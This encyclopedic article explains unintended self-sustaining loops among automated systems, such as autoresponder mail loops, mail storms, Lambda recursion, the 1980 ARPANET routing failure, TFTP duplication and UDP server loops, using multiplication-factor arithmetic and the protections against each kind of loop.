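# Unintended self-sustaining loops among bots and automated software systems

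## How programs come to keep triggering each other

In an unintended self-sustaining loop, programs keep triggering each other, or one program keeps triggering itself. These loops occur in email, on wikis, in cloud services and in home automation, wherever one program's output can become another's input. The consequences range from a mailbox full of identical notices to outages of large cloud services.

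Two out-of-office replies are enough to start a loop. Suppose two colleagues are away with automatic replies switched on, and one sends the other a last message. The recipient's mail program returns an out-of-office notice, which arrives as ordinary mail and triggers a second notice, and the second triggers a third. Lewis (2004), in *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops*, asked other users of the mail server Exim for help with this exchange, which kept arising between his own users. Microsoft's *mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in exchange 2010* describes the same sequence and gives it as the reason its mail server, Exchange 2010, leaves automatic replies off by default.

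Each of the two mail programs is a bot, a program that runs continuously and acts on its own when certain inputs arrive or at set times. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) similarly defines a bot as a program that is persistent, autonomous and reactive. A bot that replies to incoming email is also called an autoresponder. A trigger is an event that makes a program act, such as a message, an edit or an error. Some home-automation services let customers write triggers into rules of the form "IF trigger, THEN action". *SAFECHAIN* (2019) gives the example of a sensor that turns on the light when it detects someone in the room, and reports that one such service, IFTTT, ran 600 million rules a month in 2015.

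A self-sustaining loop is a chain of automatic actions that continues after its first cause is gone, because each action triggers another. In the holiday example, the first cause is the message that a person wrote. Deleting that message from both mailboxes would not stop the loop, because each new notice is triggered by the previous one.

### What a loop needs

Two programs that reply automatically form a loop only if each program's output counts as input to the other, neither records that it has already reacted, and no step uses up anything the next step needs.

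Email programs can easily trigger each other because a notice from a machine and a letter from a person arrive in the same format at the same address. The two programs don't have to do the same job. Newcastle University's *Mail loop detection* describes a case involving Sympa, a program that runs mailing lists and accepts commands by email. A user sends Sympa a command, and Sympa returns a report. The user's home-made vacation program replies to the report, Sympa processes the reply and returns another report, and the last two steps repeat.

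A single program can also trigger itself. Lambda, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a customer's code, called a function, whenever a chosen event occurs. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes a function that takes a message from a queue and writes a message to the same queue, which starts the function again. According to AWS, a common cause is that the variables for the function's source and target hold the same value.

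One program that keeps a record of its earlier reactions is enough to break the chain. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standard on the subject, forbids autoresponders to answer every message blindly and recommends that a vacation program send the same notice to the same person at most once in seven days. If such a program exchanges mail with one that keeps no record, it sends a single notice and does not respond to the reply. The record can also travel with the message. AWS attaches a counter to the events that pass between its services and stops a function after about 16 rounds in the same chain.

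Unlike most chain reactions in daily life, these loops can continue because nothing they need runs out. A row of falling dominoes also passes a trigger along, but the chain ends with the row because a fallen domino cannot fall again. A mail program that has sent a thousand notices can send the next one as easily as the first. Lambda functions do consume money in each round, along with a share of the number of functions that the customer may run at once. Neither runs short in the early rounds, so the first sign of trouble may be the bill.

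### The multiplication factor

Whether a chain dies out, continues or grows depends mainly on the multiplication factor, m, which is the average number of new triggering events that one triggering event produces. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the reproductive number, R, and count the people one patient infects. Reactor physicists call it k, which the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines as the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. Their arithmetic also applies to programs as long as m stays constant.

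Take m below 1. One event produces m further events on average, these produce m² in the next round, then m³, and so on. The expected total, with the original event included, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m),

a sum that Mummah, Hoff and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, use for diseases that pass from animals to people but cannot sustain themselves there. With m = 0.5, one event leads to 2 in all. The total climbs steeply as m approaches 1. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* compares a reproductive number of 0.1 with one of 0.9, and the formula gives average outbreaks of about 1.1 and 10 cases.

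For two autoresponders without memory, m is even closer to 1. If one message in a hundred fails to arrive, m is 0.99 and the average run is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 messages. Individual runs vary widely. Half end by the 69th message, and about one in twenty goes past 300.

Real mail systems often lose far fewer messages than that. In *Cascading Autoresponder Loops*, Young (2002) had an autoresponder on his own address and wrote to addresses that automatically issued support tickets. He usually received about 300 tickets within ten minutes, and the flow stopped only when he blocked the sender. That makes roughly 600 messages, counting both directions. If one message in a hundred were lost, only about one loop in 400 would last that long, but Young's usually did.

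With m = 1 and no losses, each message brings exactly one reply and the exchange never stops by itself. An autoresponder that ignored half of its messages at random and answered the other half twice would also average one reply per message, but every chain it took part in would eventually die out. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* sets aside the case where every individual has exactly one child as "boring", and notes that any other process of this type can last forever only if the average exceeds 1. The excluded case hardly arises among patients, but it is common among programs because a program normally does the same thing every time.

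With m = 2, the first four rounds have 2, 4, 8 and 16 events, the tenth has 1,024, and the twentieth has more than a million. Where chance plays a part, a chain with m above 1 can still die out early. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability as 1/Rⁿ for n initial cases, which is one half for a single case and R = 2. *Branching Processes* shows that chains that survive this stage grow exponentially. If a program always sends two replies to every message, the chain cannot die out by chance. It grows until it reaches a limit of memory, bandwidth or money, or until a person intervenes.

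m measures growth per round, but the length of a round varies enormously. Young's tickets came every two seconds, while Tsvetkova and colleagues found that when Wikipedia bots undid each other's edits, the reversals were typically about a month apart. A chain that doubled each round would reach its tenth round in 20 seconds at the first pace and in about ten months at the second.

The other caution is that m counts triggering events, which can be far fewer than messages. Williams (2001), in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders*, reported that one subscriber's vacation program got into a loop with a mailing list, and that the list's members received 5,000 messages before anyone caught it. A list sends each message to all its members, but here only the copy that reached the vacation program seems to have produced a new one, so m could stay at 1 while the loop filled many mailboxes.

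### Four patterns

The simplest pattern is a repeating exchange between autoresponders, or between an autoresponder and a ticket system. Traffic stays steady, with m at or just below 1, and the harm builds up over time. Such a loop can run unnoticed until someone checks the mailbox or the bill.

In a second pattern, the number of events grows. In *mail loops*, Evermann (2001) describes seeing this on a server that ran the mailing-list program Mailman. Someone had sent a request to the list's command address and gone on holiday with Outlook's vacation feature on. Mailman answered the request, and Outlook sent back two vacation notices instead of one. Mailman could not interpret the notices and replied to each with an error message, and Outlook answered those with four more notices. The number of notices doubled with each full exchange, so m was 2. Evermann remarked that one notice per message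 would have been bad enough, but the exponential growth made it worse. Programmers call the underlying fault "sorcerer's apprentice mode", which Moore defines as a bug that makes one incoming message cause several outgoing ones, each of which triggers the same bug when it arrives. A fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new copies of itself until the machine runs out of resources, grows in the same way inside one computer.

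Programs can also keep triggering each other without exchanging messages, by switching a shared state back and forth. Two smart-home rules can do this if one turns a lamp off whenever it goes on and the other turns it on whenever it goes off. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) calls this "Loop Triggering" and lists three requirements: each rule's action must trigger the other rule, the two actions must set the same device to opposite states, and the conditions attached to the rules must be able to hold at the same time. On Wikipedia, the shared state is a page's text, and bots switch it by reverting the page to an earlier version. Only the page's edit history grows, so the loop is easy to overlook. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that some of these disputes between bots lasted for years.

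The remaining pattern is an overload that sustains itself. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5 (*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, 2025). A client that gets no answer within nine seconds resends its request, up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then let it return to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

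The reason is the length of the queue. Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one waits around ten seconds. This exceeds the client's limit, so the client sends the request again, which helps keep the queue long. Without retries, the server would have cleared its backlog after the spike. Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that persists after its trigger is removed because the system's own reactions keep it going. In such a system, the multiplication factor rises with the length of the queue. Small disturbances fade while the queue is short because few requests lead to retries, but past the critical length nearly every request does, and the system stays overloaded even after outside demand returns to normal.

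The patterns overlap. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large commercial gaming platform in which a self-sustaining failure appeared as oscillation in the number of active servers, without any of the usual signs of overload. The paper traces metastable failures in general to cycles among components that would each settle down if left alone. For example, it makes sense for a client to repeat an unanswered request and for a server to process requests in order of arrival. But after a surge, these two rules together can leave the server spending its capacity on repeats of requests it has already answered. The same is true of the vacation replies, where each program does what its owner asked and the fault lies in the combination.

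### Loops by accident and by design

Some programs are designed to trigger further copies or runs of themselves. A computer worm, for example, copies itself from machine to machine and is designed to have a multiplication factor above 1. Tsvetkova and colleagues list viruses and worms among malevolent bots, separate from the well-meant editing bots they studied. Harmless programs can also loop by design. AWS advises against building functions that call themselves, but it lets customers switch off loop detection for functions that are meant to do so. AWS (2026), announcing that this detection now covers all its commercial regions, names misconfiguration and code defects as causes of unintended loops.

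The same arithmetic of m applies to intended loops, unintended loops and growing populations of bacteria. Evolution requires more than growth in numbers. The copies must also differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer further copies because of those differences.

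## Automatic email replies that answer each other

Young's loop of 2002, which produced about 300 support tickets in ten minutes, involved only two programs:

1. Young writes to a support address.
2. The ticket system there opens a ticket and emails him a confirmation.
3. His autoresponder answers the confirmation as it would any other message.
4. The ticket system takes the answer for a new request, opens another ticket and sends another confirmation.

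Steps 3 and 4 then alternate with m at 1, at a pace that depends on how fast the two servers work.

A ticket system can avoid step 4 if it recognises the message as a reply and files it under the existing ticket without sending another confirmation. It can do this using message IDs, since every email has one and a reply normally quotes the ID of the message it answers. *Helpmonks Email Delay Postmortem* (Nitai, 2019) describes an update that set these IDs incorrectly at Helpmonks, a provider of shared mailboxes. The system began to accept messages from other Helpmonks mailboxes, and some of those messages entered an endless loop with an automatic reply. Incoming mail for all customers arrived two hours late one morning in January 2019 and up to four hours late the next.

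The loop produced thousands of emails, each larger than the one before. Messages grow like this when every reply includes the text it answers. If each reply adds 5 kilobytes, the thousandth message is 5 megabytes and the thousand together take up about 2.5 gigabytes. The total size grows with the square of the number of rounds, even though m is only 1. Moore recommends that automatic replies leave out most of the original message.

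On 14 February 2026, an automatic acknowledgement of a support request at the cryptocurrency company BitGo opened a new case in the company's own support system, which then sent another acknowledgement. BitGo's *Duplicate 'Case Received' Auto-Reply Loop* reports about 758 tickets in 28 minutes, with subject lines that grew to repeat "Case Received" 15 or more times. A second BitGo page gives the count as 778. Either figure means roughly one ticket every two seconds, the pace of Young's loop nearly 24 years earlier. Each ticket had its own case number, so a limit of one acknowledgement per case would not have stopped the loop.

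### What a mailing list adds

A mailing list can raise m above 1 because it copies every message to all its members. If k members have autoresponders that reply to the list, one automatic notice sent to the list triggers k more replies.

Suppose a mailing list has 1,000 members, and five of them have autoresponders that reply to the list's address and keep no record of earlier replies. One post triggers five replies. The list sends each reply to every member, including all five autoresponders, so 25 more replies come back, then 125, then 625. After four rounds, the list has received 780 automatic replies and sent out 780,000 copies of them.

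Here m is 5. If the list did not send members copies of their own posts, each notice would reach only four autoresponders and m would be 4. The loop would be much milder if the notices went to the author of each message instead of the list. The author would get five notices, and if the author also had an autoresponder, this would start five separate exchanges, each with m = 1.

A single autoresponder can create a loop if a mailing list sends the autoresponder's notices back to it. In August 2022, an out-of-office program at RIPE NCC, the internet registry for Europe, answered its own notice each time the list delivered it. One working group's list received 477 copies, according to González Berdasco (2022) in *Autoresponders*. The count relies on his post because RIPE NCC removed the messages from its archives, as an apology sent the same day confirms.

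The same thing happened on 10 November 2025 on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, which is for people who run large networks. About 90 of the 293 messages in that month's archive (NANOG, 2025) are one subscriber's away notices. Judging by the subject lines, about a third of these answered an earlier notice from the same program, and the rest answered people's posts, some of them days old. One notice, sent at 12:25 UTC, answers another sent at 12:06. If that 19-minute gap was typical, it explains why few chains got beyond a second notice. Hamel (2025), who was looking after the list's server, wrote that the trouble had started at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, while he was asleep. He cleared the notices still in the queue but could not stop those already sent.

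### Mail storms

The largest email floods are large mainly because the mailing list is long, and people often write most of the messages. On 14 November 2016, a consultant in the English health service emailed what she thought was a group of fewer than 20. A configuration error sent her message to about 840,000 accounts, and many recipients used "reply all". *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (Digital Health News, 2017), which draws on an official report, gives a total of 500 million emails in 75 minutes. The system normally carried three to five million a day.

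The software sent each reply to all 840,000 accounts, so about 600 messages to the list would account for that total. Fewer than one account holder in a thousand needed to reply. Digital Health News gives no separate figure for automatic replies. The flood ended after administrators disabled "reply all" and deleted the list.

Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004) estimates the size of an earlier storm at the company, including the automatic share. Employees found themselves on an unexplained mailing list called Bedlam DL3 and wrote to the whole list asking to leave it. Larry Osterman, who wrote the account, assumes that 1,000 of the 13,000 members replied, producing 13 million messages. He also assumes that 200 of them requested receipts and that every recipient's software returned one, adding 2.6 million. On these assumptions, people's replies made up five-sixths of the traffic, and automatic receipts,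 which triggered no further receipts, made up one-sixth.

The same storm did start a self-sustaining loop inside the mail servers. The program that passed messages between them crashed on any message with more than 8,000 recipients, after delivering it to the first 8,000. When it restarted, the message was still in its queue, so it delivered the message to the same 8,000 people and crashed again. Recovery took about two days.

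Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) describes another Microsoft email storm, in which software wrote nearly all the messages. Someone sent a message to a list of 2,500 people with the list as the sender, then tried to recall it. Each recipient's copy of Outlook sent the sender a report on whether the recall had worked. Because the list was the sender, each of the 2,500 reports went to all 2,500 people, making 6.25 million emails. The reports triggered no further messages, so the flood ended when the servers cleared the backlog several hours later.

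### What each protection breaks

When Young asked for help in 2002, experts disagreed about how programs should mark automatic mail. Besides the "From" line that people read, an email has a return address on its envelope, which servers use for error messages. Woodhouse told Young that automatic replies should leave the envelope address empty, as error messages do, and that autoresponders should never answer a message whose envelope address is empty. Another expert on the Exim Users Mailing List (2002) objected that this confused automatic replies with error messages. He wrote that the de facto standard was a header called Precedence. Headers are labelled lines at the top of an email, and most mail programs show only a few of them.

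Moore's standard, RFC 3834, followed two years later. It contains four main protections, which break the loop in different places.

**An empty return address** leaves the other program with nowhere to send its reply. The standard directs vacation programs to reply only to the envelope address and forbids any reply to an empty one. If the ticket system in Young's case had sent its confirmations with an empty return address, his autoresponder would have stopped at step 3. The standard permits the empty address but does not require it, so a sender may instead use a special address that never replies automatically.

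**The Auto-Submitted header** marks a message as generated by a program. Automatic replies should have the value "auto-replied", and scheduled messages such as nightly reports should have "auto-generated". An autoresponder should not answer a message whose header has any value other than "no". In Young's loop, this header could have stopped either program from replying, whichever address it used for its replies.

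**The limit on repeat replies**, normally one to each sender in seven days, works even if the other side doesn't mark its messages as automatic. In the mailing list example, each of the five programs could reply once to the original author and once to each of the five programs, including itself, for a total of at most 30 notices. The limit applies to vacation programs and similar responders. Moore sets no such limit for services that people write to expecting an automatic answer, such as a ticket system that confirms requests.

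**The rule on list mail** prevents the multiplication. A vacation program should reply only if its owner's address is listed as a recipient, for example in the "To" or "Cc" line. A message sent through a list usually has the list's address there instead. If all five autoresponders in the example followed this rule, m would fall from 5 to 0.

The Precedence header field is older than these rules and has no agreed definition. Mailing lists and bulk senders typically set it to "list", "bulk" or "junk", and many vacation programs do not reply to mail with those values. Moore allows but does not recommend using it, because programs interpret it differently.

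Microsoft has its own header, X-Auto-Response-Suppress, in which the sender lists the kinds of automatic response it does not want. In Microsoft's specification, "OOF" means out-of-office notices and "AutoReply" means other automatic replies. Delivery reports and read notifications have separate values, and "All" covers everything. According to a companion page, senders may instead use the Precedence header with any value.

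### Why loops survive the standard

A mark identifying automatic replies stops a loop only if one program sets it and the other checks for it. Even in 2002, two carefully written programs could fail to meet this condition. Suppose one marks its replies with a Precedence header and ignores incoming mail marked the same way, while the other sends its replies with an empty return address and ignores mail whose return address is empty. Neither checks for the other's mark, so if the first program replies to the address in the "From" line, the two keep answering each other.

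Tournoij (2015) wrote a detector for automatic mail and ran it on about 100,000 emails from his own archive and a company's. Some systems used none of the well-defined headers, so he had to look for indirect signs, such as "noreply" in the address or traces of the software library that had created the message. These signs can also match ordinary mail. One library's name appeared in the message IDs of thousands of newsletters and order confirmations, but also in those of about 5 ordinary messages out of 50,000.

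A program can also misread an email's headers and mistake a person's message for an automatic one. Jitbit, which makes help-desk software, once treated the X-Auto-Response-Suppress header as a sign of automatic mail and lost tens of legitimate emails the same day. The header means the sender wants no automatic replies, and a person's message can have it too.

In the RIPE case, the out-of-office program replied even though the list had correctly set Precedence to "list". *X-Auto-Response-Suppress header* (George, 2012) reproduces a complaint by another administrator, David Skoll, that Microsoft's software ignored both Precedence and the standard list headers. To stop the replies, Skoll added Microsoft's header to his list mail.

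Some developers had reasons not to make their software check for headers that mark mail as automatic. In *Auto-Reply : Implement proper behavior to avoid loops (precedence header)*, jmdesp asked Mozilla to make its mail program respect the Precedence and Auto-Submitted headers. One objection was that spammers could add such a header to prevent automatic replies to their mail. The request stayed open for about 18 years before Mozilla closed it as a duplicate of another request.

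Users can also bypass a protection. After the loop of November 2025, a member of the network operators' list blamed Microsoft Exchange, and Hamel replied that Exchange sends only one notice to each sender. The thread does not show which program sent the notices. Microsoft confirms the one-notice limit for its out-of-office feature, but suggests setting up a rule for anyone who wants to answer every message. A commenter on Microsoft's Exchange blog warns that two colleagues who both set up such a rule can start a loop.

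Support systems are especially prone to these loops because they are expected to reply promptly to every message, even from strangers. In July 2025, JHarlowe reported in *autoresponder emails from customers creating ticket loops* that the support platform Intercom kept exchanging emails with customers' own support systems, even though the option to send autoresponder mail to the spam folder was already on.

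For such systems, the remaining defence is a limit on frequency, which needs no cooperation from the other side. Tournoij's program sends at most one automatic reply to an address every five minutes. This would have ended Young's loop, because the next confirmation would have arrived within seconds and gone unanswered. WHMCS's *Email Loop Errors* describes a similar limit in a billing and support system for web hosts. By default, the system blocks new tickets from an address that has sent 10 emails within 15 minutes, a threshold Young's loop would have reached in about 20 seconds.

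Neither limit would stop an exchange in which each reply takes 19 minutes, like the one between the two notices on the network operators' list. Moore's seven-day limit would stop it after the first reply. But a help desk that adopted the same limit would not send a confirmation for a customer's second request that week.

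## Network messages that circulate or multiply without end

Computers in a network pass on messages that other machines created, whereas the programs in an email loop write a new message in every round. A network message can therefore keep circulating after the machine that created it has gone offline. This happened on 27 October 1980 on the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. For several hours, almost none of its nodes could communicate reliably with any other. Rosen (1981) described the failure in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* for Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network.

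### The ARPANET failure of 1980

The nodes of the ARPANET were small computers called Interface Message Processors, or IMPs. Each IMP chose routes for traffic based on which lines were working and how slow they were. To supply this information, every IMP sent out a routing update between one and twelve times a minute, listing its working neighbours and the average delay on the line to each.

These updates spread by a method called flooding:

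1. An IMP writes an update, gives it a sequence number and sends a copy to each neighbour.
2. Each neighbour compares the number with that of the last update it accepted from the same author.
3. If the stored update is later, the neighbour discards the new one.
4. If the new update is later, the neighbour stores it and sends a copy to all its own neighbours, including the one that delivered it.

The copy sent back served as a receipt. An IMP that did not get one within about a tenth of a second sent the update again. An update normally reached the whole network in about that time, and the copying then stopped because each IMP accepted the update only once.

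The sequence number had six bits, so it ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. "Later" could not simply mean "higher", since 0 follows 63. Instead, update n counted as later than update m if

n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32.

If the numbers are arranged on a clock face with 64 hours, n is later than m when the way forward from m to n is shorter than the way back. When the two are opposite each other, the higher number is later.

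During the failure, routing updates filled most of the IMPs' buffers, the memory that holds waiting messages. All of them came from one machine, IMP 50, and they stood in the queue in the order 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44, and so on. By the rule above:

- 40 is later than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32, the largest difference allowed.
- 44 is later than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4.
- 8 is later than 44, because 8 is the lower number and 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32.

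Going from 8 to 40 is 32 steps forward, from 40 to 44 is 4, and from 44 back to 8 is 28, which makes a full circle of 64. None of the three updates was the latest, so an IMP that held 8 replaced it with 40, then with 44, then with 8 again, and sent copies to its neighbours each time. IMP 50 was off the network throughout, but its updates kept circulating. Each copy kept the number of the one before, which makes the updates close to replicators.

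In normal operation, these three numbers could not have been in the network together. At a dozen updates a minute, IMP 50 needed more than two and a half minutes to get from 8 to 40, and by then update 8 would have been long gone. Rosen found the likely explanation by writing the numbers in binary:

| Sequence number | Binary form |
|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 |
| 40 | 101000 |
| 8 | 001000 |

Each number differs from the one above it by a single 1 that has become a 0, and the three updates were otherwise identical. IMP 50 had been malfunctioning just before the outage, and its neighbour, IMP 29, had a hardware fault that made it drop bits. Rosen inferred that only update 44 was real, and that one of the two machines had corrupted the update's number twice while resending it.

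Each update travelled with a checksum, a number computed from its contents to reveal errors such as dropped bits. But an IMP that had to resend an update rebuilt it from a table in memory, which the checksum did not protect. Checking the table at every use would have taken too much processing time or memory. The hardware could also check its memory for dropped bits, but the operators had turned this feature off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine.

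An IMP sent a copy of every update it accepted to each of its neighbours, so one accepted update could lead to several more. The neighbours discarded some of the copies, since an IMP that holds update 44 accepts update 8 but not update 40 or another copy of 44. The rest were enough to fill the buffers and, because routing had high priority, to take up most of the processors' time. Neighbouring IMPs tested the line between them with short messages called HELLO and I-HEARD-YOU. IMPs with no free buffers could not receive these messages, so they declared working lines dead and cut the connections that ran over them.

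Restarting individual IMPs did not help, because each one received the bad updates again from its neighbours as soon as it rejoined the network. Restarting all of them together would have ended the loop immediately, but within an hour the engineers devised a software patch that avoided the need for this by making every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Sending a patch to all IMPs normally took minutes, but this one took several hours because most IMPs had no staff on site and the control centre could reach them only through the failing network.

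To prevent a repeat, the engineers decided to change "≤ 32" in the rule to "< 32". With this change, 40 no longer counts as later than 8, which breaks the circle. The new rule also prevents any other circle caused by two dropped bits, because such a circle requires dropping the highest bit, which is worth 32, and this always leaves a gap of exactly 32. But three updates numbered 10, 30 and 50 would still replace each other in turn if some other fault put them in the network together. Rosen wrote that he could not rule out related problems. He thought the network needed a general alarm that would detect when any high-priority process used too much of a machine, and would then put the machine into a state from which the control centre could restart it.

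A failure of AT&T's long-distance telephone network in 1990 also spread through status messages, but each message was new. When a switch recovered from a fault, it sent its neighbours a message that it was back in service, which made them fail. When they recovered, they sent out similar messages, which could bring down more switches or the first one again. Unlike the corrupted messages in the ARPANET loop, these messages were correct, and the fault was in the software that received them.

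### One late acknowledgement doubles a file transfer

The Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP) is a simple method of copying files, which routers and internet phones use to load their software. The sender divides a file into numbered blocks and waits for the receiver to acknowledge each block before it sends the next. In the original protocol, either side could respond to an old duplicate by resending its current packet. Braden (1989), in *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, required developers to fix the resulting bug, known as the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome". Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome* reproduces the passage, with a trace that runs like this:

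1. The sender transmits block 5. The receiver acknowledges it, but the acknowledgement is slow to arrive.
2. The sender's timer runs out, so it transmits block 5 again, and the receiver acknowledges it again.
3. The first acknowledgement arrives, and the sender transmits block 6.
4. The second acknowledgement arrives, and the sender transmits block 6 again.
5. The receiver acknowledges both copies of block 6, and the sender answers each acknowledgement with a copy of block 7.

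From then on, both sides send everything twice. A 1,000-block file takes about 2,000 data packets if the delay comes near the start.

In TFTP, each packet triggers one reply, so m is 1 and the bug does not cause the exponential growth that its name suggests and that Evermann saw on his mailing-list server. The timer starts a second chain in step 2, and the two chains then run side by side at a constant rate. Another late acknowledgement can make the timer add a third chain, so three delays would produce four copies of each packet, while repeated doubling would produce eight. According to Braden's standard, growth can still happen less directly, because congestion often causes the delay and duplicate packets add to the congestion, much as retries can in an overloaded service.

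If the network loses a packet, one of the two chains ends and the transfer returns to normal. Otherwise the duplication lasts until the end of the file. The file arrives intact unless the transfer slows so much that it times out, so a user may never notice the problem.

To prevent this, the sender must never resend a block in response to a duplicate acknowledgement. In step 4, it would then do nothing, and the second chain would end. The sender still needs its timer to resend lost blocks. The receiver can keep acknowledging duplicates, because the loop ends if just one side stops responding to them.

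More than 20 years later, Garrod (2011), in *potential TFTP bug*, reported that the fault was still present in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He hesitated to apply the standard fix alone because, without the duplicates, a single lost packet could hold up a transfer for 15 seconds, curl's default wait before resending a block.

Doerfler (2021), in *shadow stream TFTP session*, reported the same pattern in software for a small embedded computer. The software waited only 0.4 seconds for the first block of a file, but 6 seconds for later ones. On a slower network, the first block apparently arrived just after the timeout. The software repeated its request, received the first block twice, acknowledged both copies, and then received every later block twice as well. Because no packets were lost, the duplication continued until the transfer ended. Doerfler proposed lengthening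 the first timeout and making the receiving program silently drop any block it did not expect.

### Servers that answer errors with errors

TFTP is also one of nine protocols in which *Loopy Hell(ow)* (Pan, Ascheman and Rossow, 2024) found servers that can keep triggering each other. Typically, two servers each respond to an error message with another error message.

The servers' makers did not intend these loops, but an attacker could start one by sending a single message with a forged sender address. This is possible because the protocols run over UDP, a basic way of sending messages on the internet that has no built-in check of who sent them. The attacker would not need to control either server and could not stop the loop once it started. The researchers knew of no such attack at the time of the announcement, according to *Loop DoS*, a statement from CISPA, the German security institute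 where they work.

Two of the affected protocols are in constant use: the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which sets computers' clocks. Six others are left over from the early internet: Echo, Chargen, Quote of the Day, Time, Daytime and Active Users. Most of these old services reply to any message (an Echo server, for example, returns whatever it receives), so almost any two of them can form a loop.

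Testing every pair among millions of servers was impossible, so Pan and colleagues predicted loops from the behaviour of single servers. For DNS, NTP and TFTP, they sent each server up to 30 different messages, most of which a correct server would ignore or reject. They sorted the replies into kinds, then sent samples of each kind to all the servers to see how each responded. They mapped the results, using an arrow from one kind of message to another to represent the servers that answer the first with the second. A closed path on this map is a possible loop, and the researchers looked for closed paths of up to four steps. For example, if server A answers kind 1 with kind 2, and server B answers kind 2 with kind 1, the two should keep answering each other.

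They then tested a sample of the predicted pairs, usually 100 for each closed path and 1,000 for each of the old protocols. A relay they controlled passed messages between the two servers in each pair, handling at most three packets a second for each server. Once a pair had exchanged more than 25 packets, the relay stopped and they counted the pair as a loop.

| Protocol | Servers predicted to loop | Tested pairs that looped | Estimated servers |
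|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 140,300 | 70.1% | 98,400 |
| NTP | 86,500 | 95.2% | 82,300 |
| TFTP | 22,500 | 84.5% | 19,000 |
| Six old protocols | 123,600 | 78.1% | 96,500 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and its total is the study's estimate of about 296,000 servers, which CISPA rounds to 300,000. This estimate is probably too low. A test fails if either server has gone offline, so the share of working servers must be higher than the share of working pairs. However, the relay was slow, so a server that limits faster traffic could pass the test and still end a real loop after a short time.

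About 98,700 of the DNS addresses belong to two closed paths that involve the names of censored websites, and 90% of these addresses are in Iran. Pan and colleagues attribute the Iranian replies to the country's censorship equipment rather than to faulty servers. The equipment injects a forged answer when it detects a message about a blocked site. It probably sits at the edge of the national network, so two addresses inside Iran might not form a loop with each other. The researchers therefore tested Iranian addresses only with addresses abroad.

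Under the standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP, servers should not reply to errors or to other servers' responses. This rule would prevent most of these loops, but some programs do not follow it, as with email. All the NTP loops consisted of error messages, and some probably came from old versions of a popular time server, whose developers fixed the fault in 2009.

The rule also fails when a server does not recognise an error message as one. On their own machines, Pan and colleagues got a DNS server and a TFTP server to exchange errors without end. Each treated the other's error as a malformed request in its own protocol and replied with another error. It is therefore safest for a server not to reply to a message that makes no sense to it, but people then lose error messages that would help them find faults.

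How long such a loop would last depends on packet loss. UDP does not resend lost packets, so any loss ends the loop, according to the researchers' advisory quoted by SecurityWeek. By the formula for chains with m below 1, a loss of one packet in 10,000 gives an average run of 10,000 messages. A loop that overfilled its own line would tend to end, because a full line drops packets. However, an attacker could start many loops at once and restart any that ended.

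Loops involving servers that send more than one reply to each message would be harder to stop. Pan and colleagues found about 1,900 such servers for Chargen alone. Most of the servers with this fault sent between two and nine replies, and a few sent dozens or hundreds. In a loop with one of them, m could exceed 1 and the number of parallel chains could grow exponentially, so losing a single packet would make little difference.

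The scans date from January 2024, and repairs since then have been partial. CERT/CC's *Implementations of UDP-based application protocols are vulnerable to network loops* (2024), a notice from a centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, lists the responses of 20 suppliers as of October 2024:

- MikroTik, which makes routers, fixed its TFTP service.
- Broadcom gave its customers a patch for older router software. Its newer software no longer contains the faulty program.
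- Microsoft said it would consider a fix for a future version of Windows.
- Zyxel will not repair six old firewall models that it no longer supports, and Honeywell reported that its affected products are also out of support.

CERT/CC lists the status of 11 of the 20 suppliers as unknown. These include Brother, although Pan and colleagues report that it had confirmed the fault in its TFTP software. The researchers could not trace about 80% of the affected machines to a product, so most may use products from suppliers not on the list. To reach the owners directly, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure machines, began daily reports of affected addresses in March 2024. In its *Loop DoS Report*, the foundation asks recipients to identify the product so that it can alert the supplier.

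### What hop limits and duplicate detection can stop

Faulty routing tables can send a packet round in a circle. The designers of the internet expected this and gave every packet a counter, the hop limit, to stop it from circulating forever. The sender sets the counter to a starting value, each router that forwards the packet lowers it by one, and a router that lowers it to zero discards the packet.

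The *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report* from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre explains that a hop limit does not stop loops between servers. Each packet arrives normally after a few hops, and the server then sends a new packet with a full counter. For the same reason, a hop limit would not have stopped the duplicate blocks in TFTP, AT&T's recovery messages or Young's support tickets.

A counter carries over from one reply to the next only if each program copies it from the message it receives to the message it sends, as in AWS's loop detection. On the ARPANET, a counter inside each routing update could have ended the loop, because every IMP passed on the update's contents. The counter would have needed to start high enough for an update to cross the whole network.

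With duplicate detection, the receiver keeps a record of messages it has handled and ignores repeats. The ARPANET's sequence numbers were a simple form of this, but each IMP stored only one number for each author. When 44 replaced 40 and 8 replaced 44, the IMP no longer had a record of 40.

An IMP that kept a longer record of updates, covering the last five minutes, could have discarded all three updates after first receiving them. At a dozen updates a minute, a working IMP takes more than five minutes to use all 64 numbers, so any number that reappeared sooner had to belong to a repeated update. The IMP would still have had to acknowledge the repeats, because its neighbours would otherwise have kept resending them.

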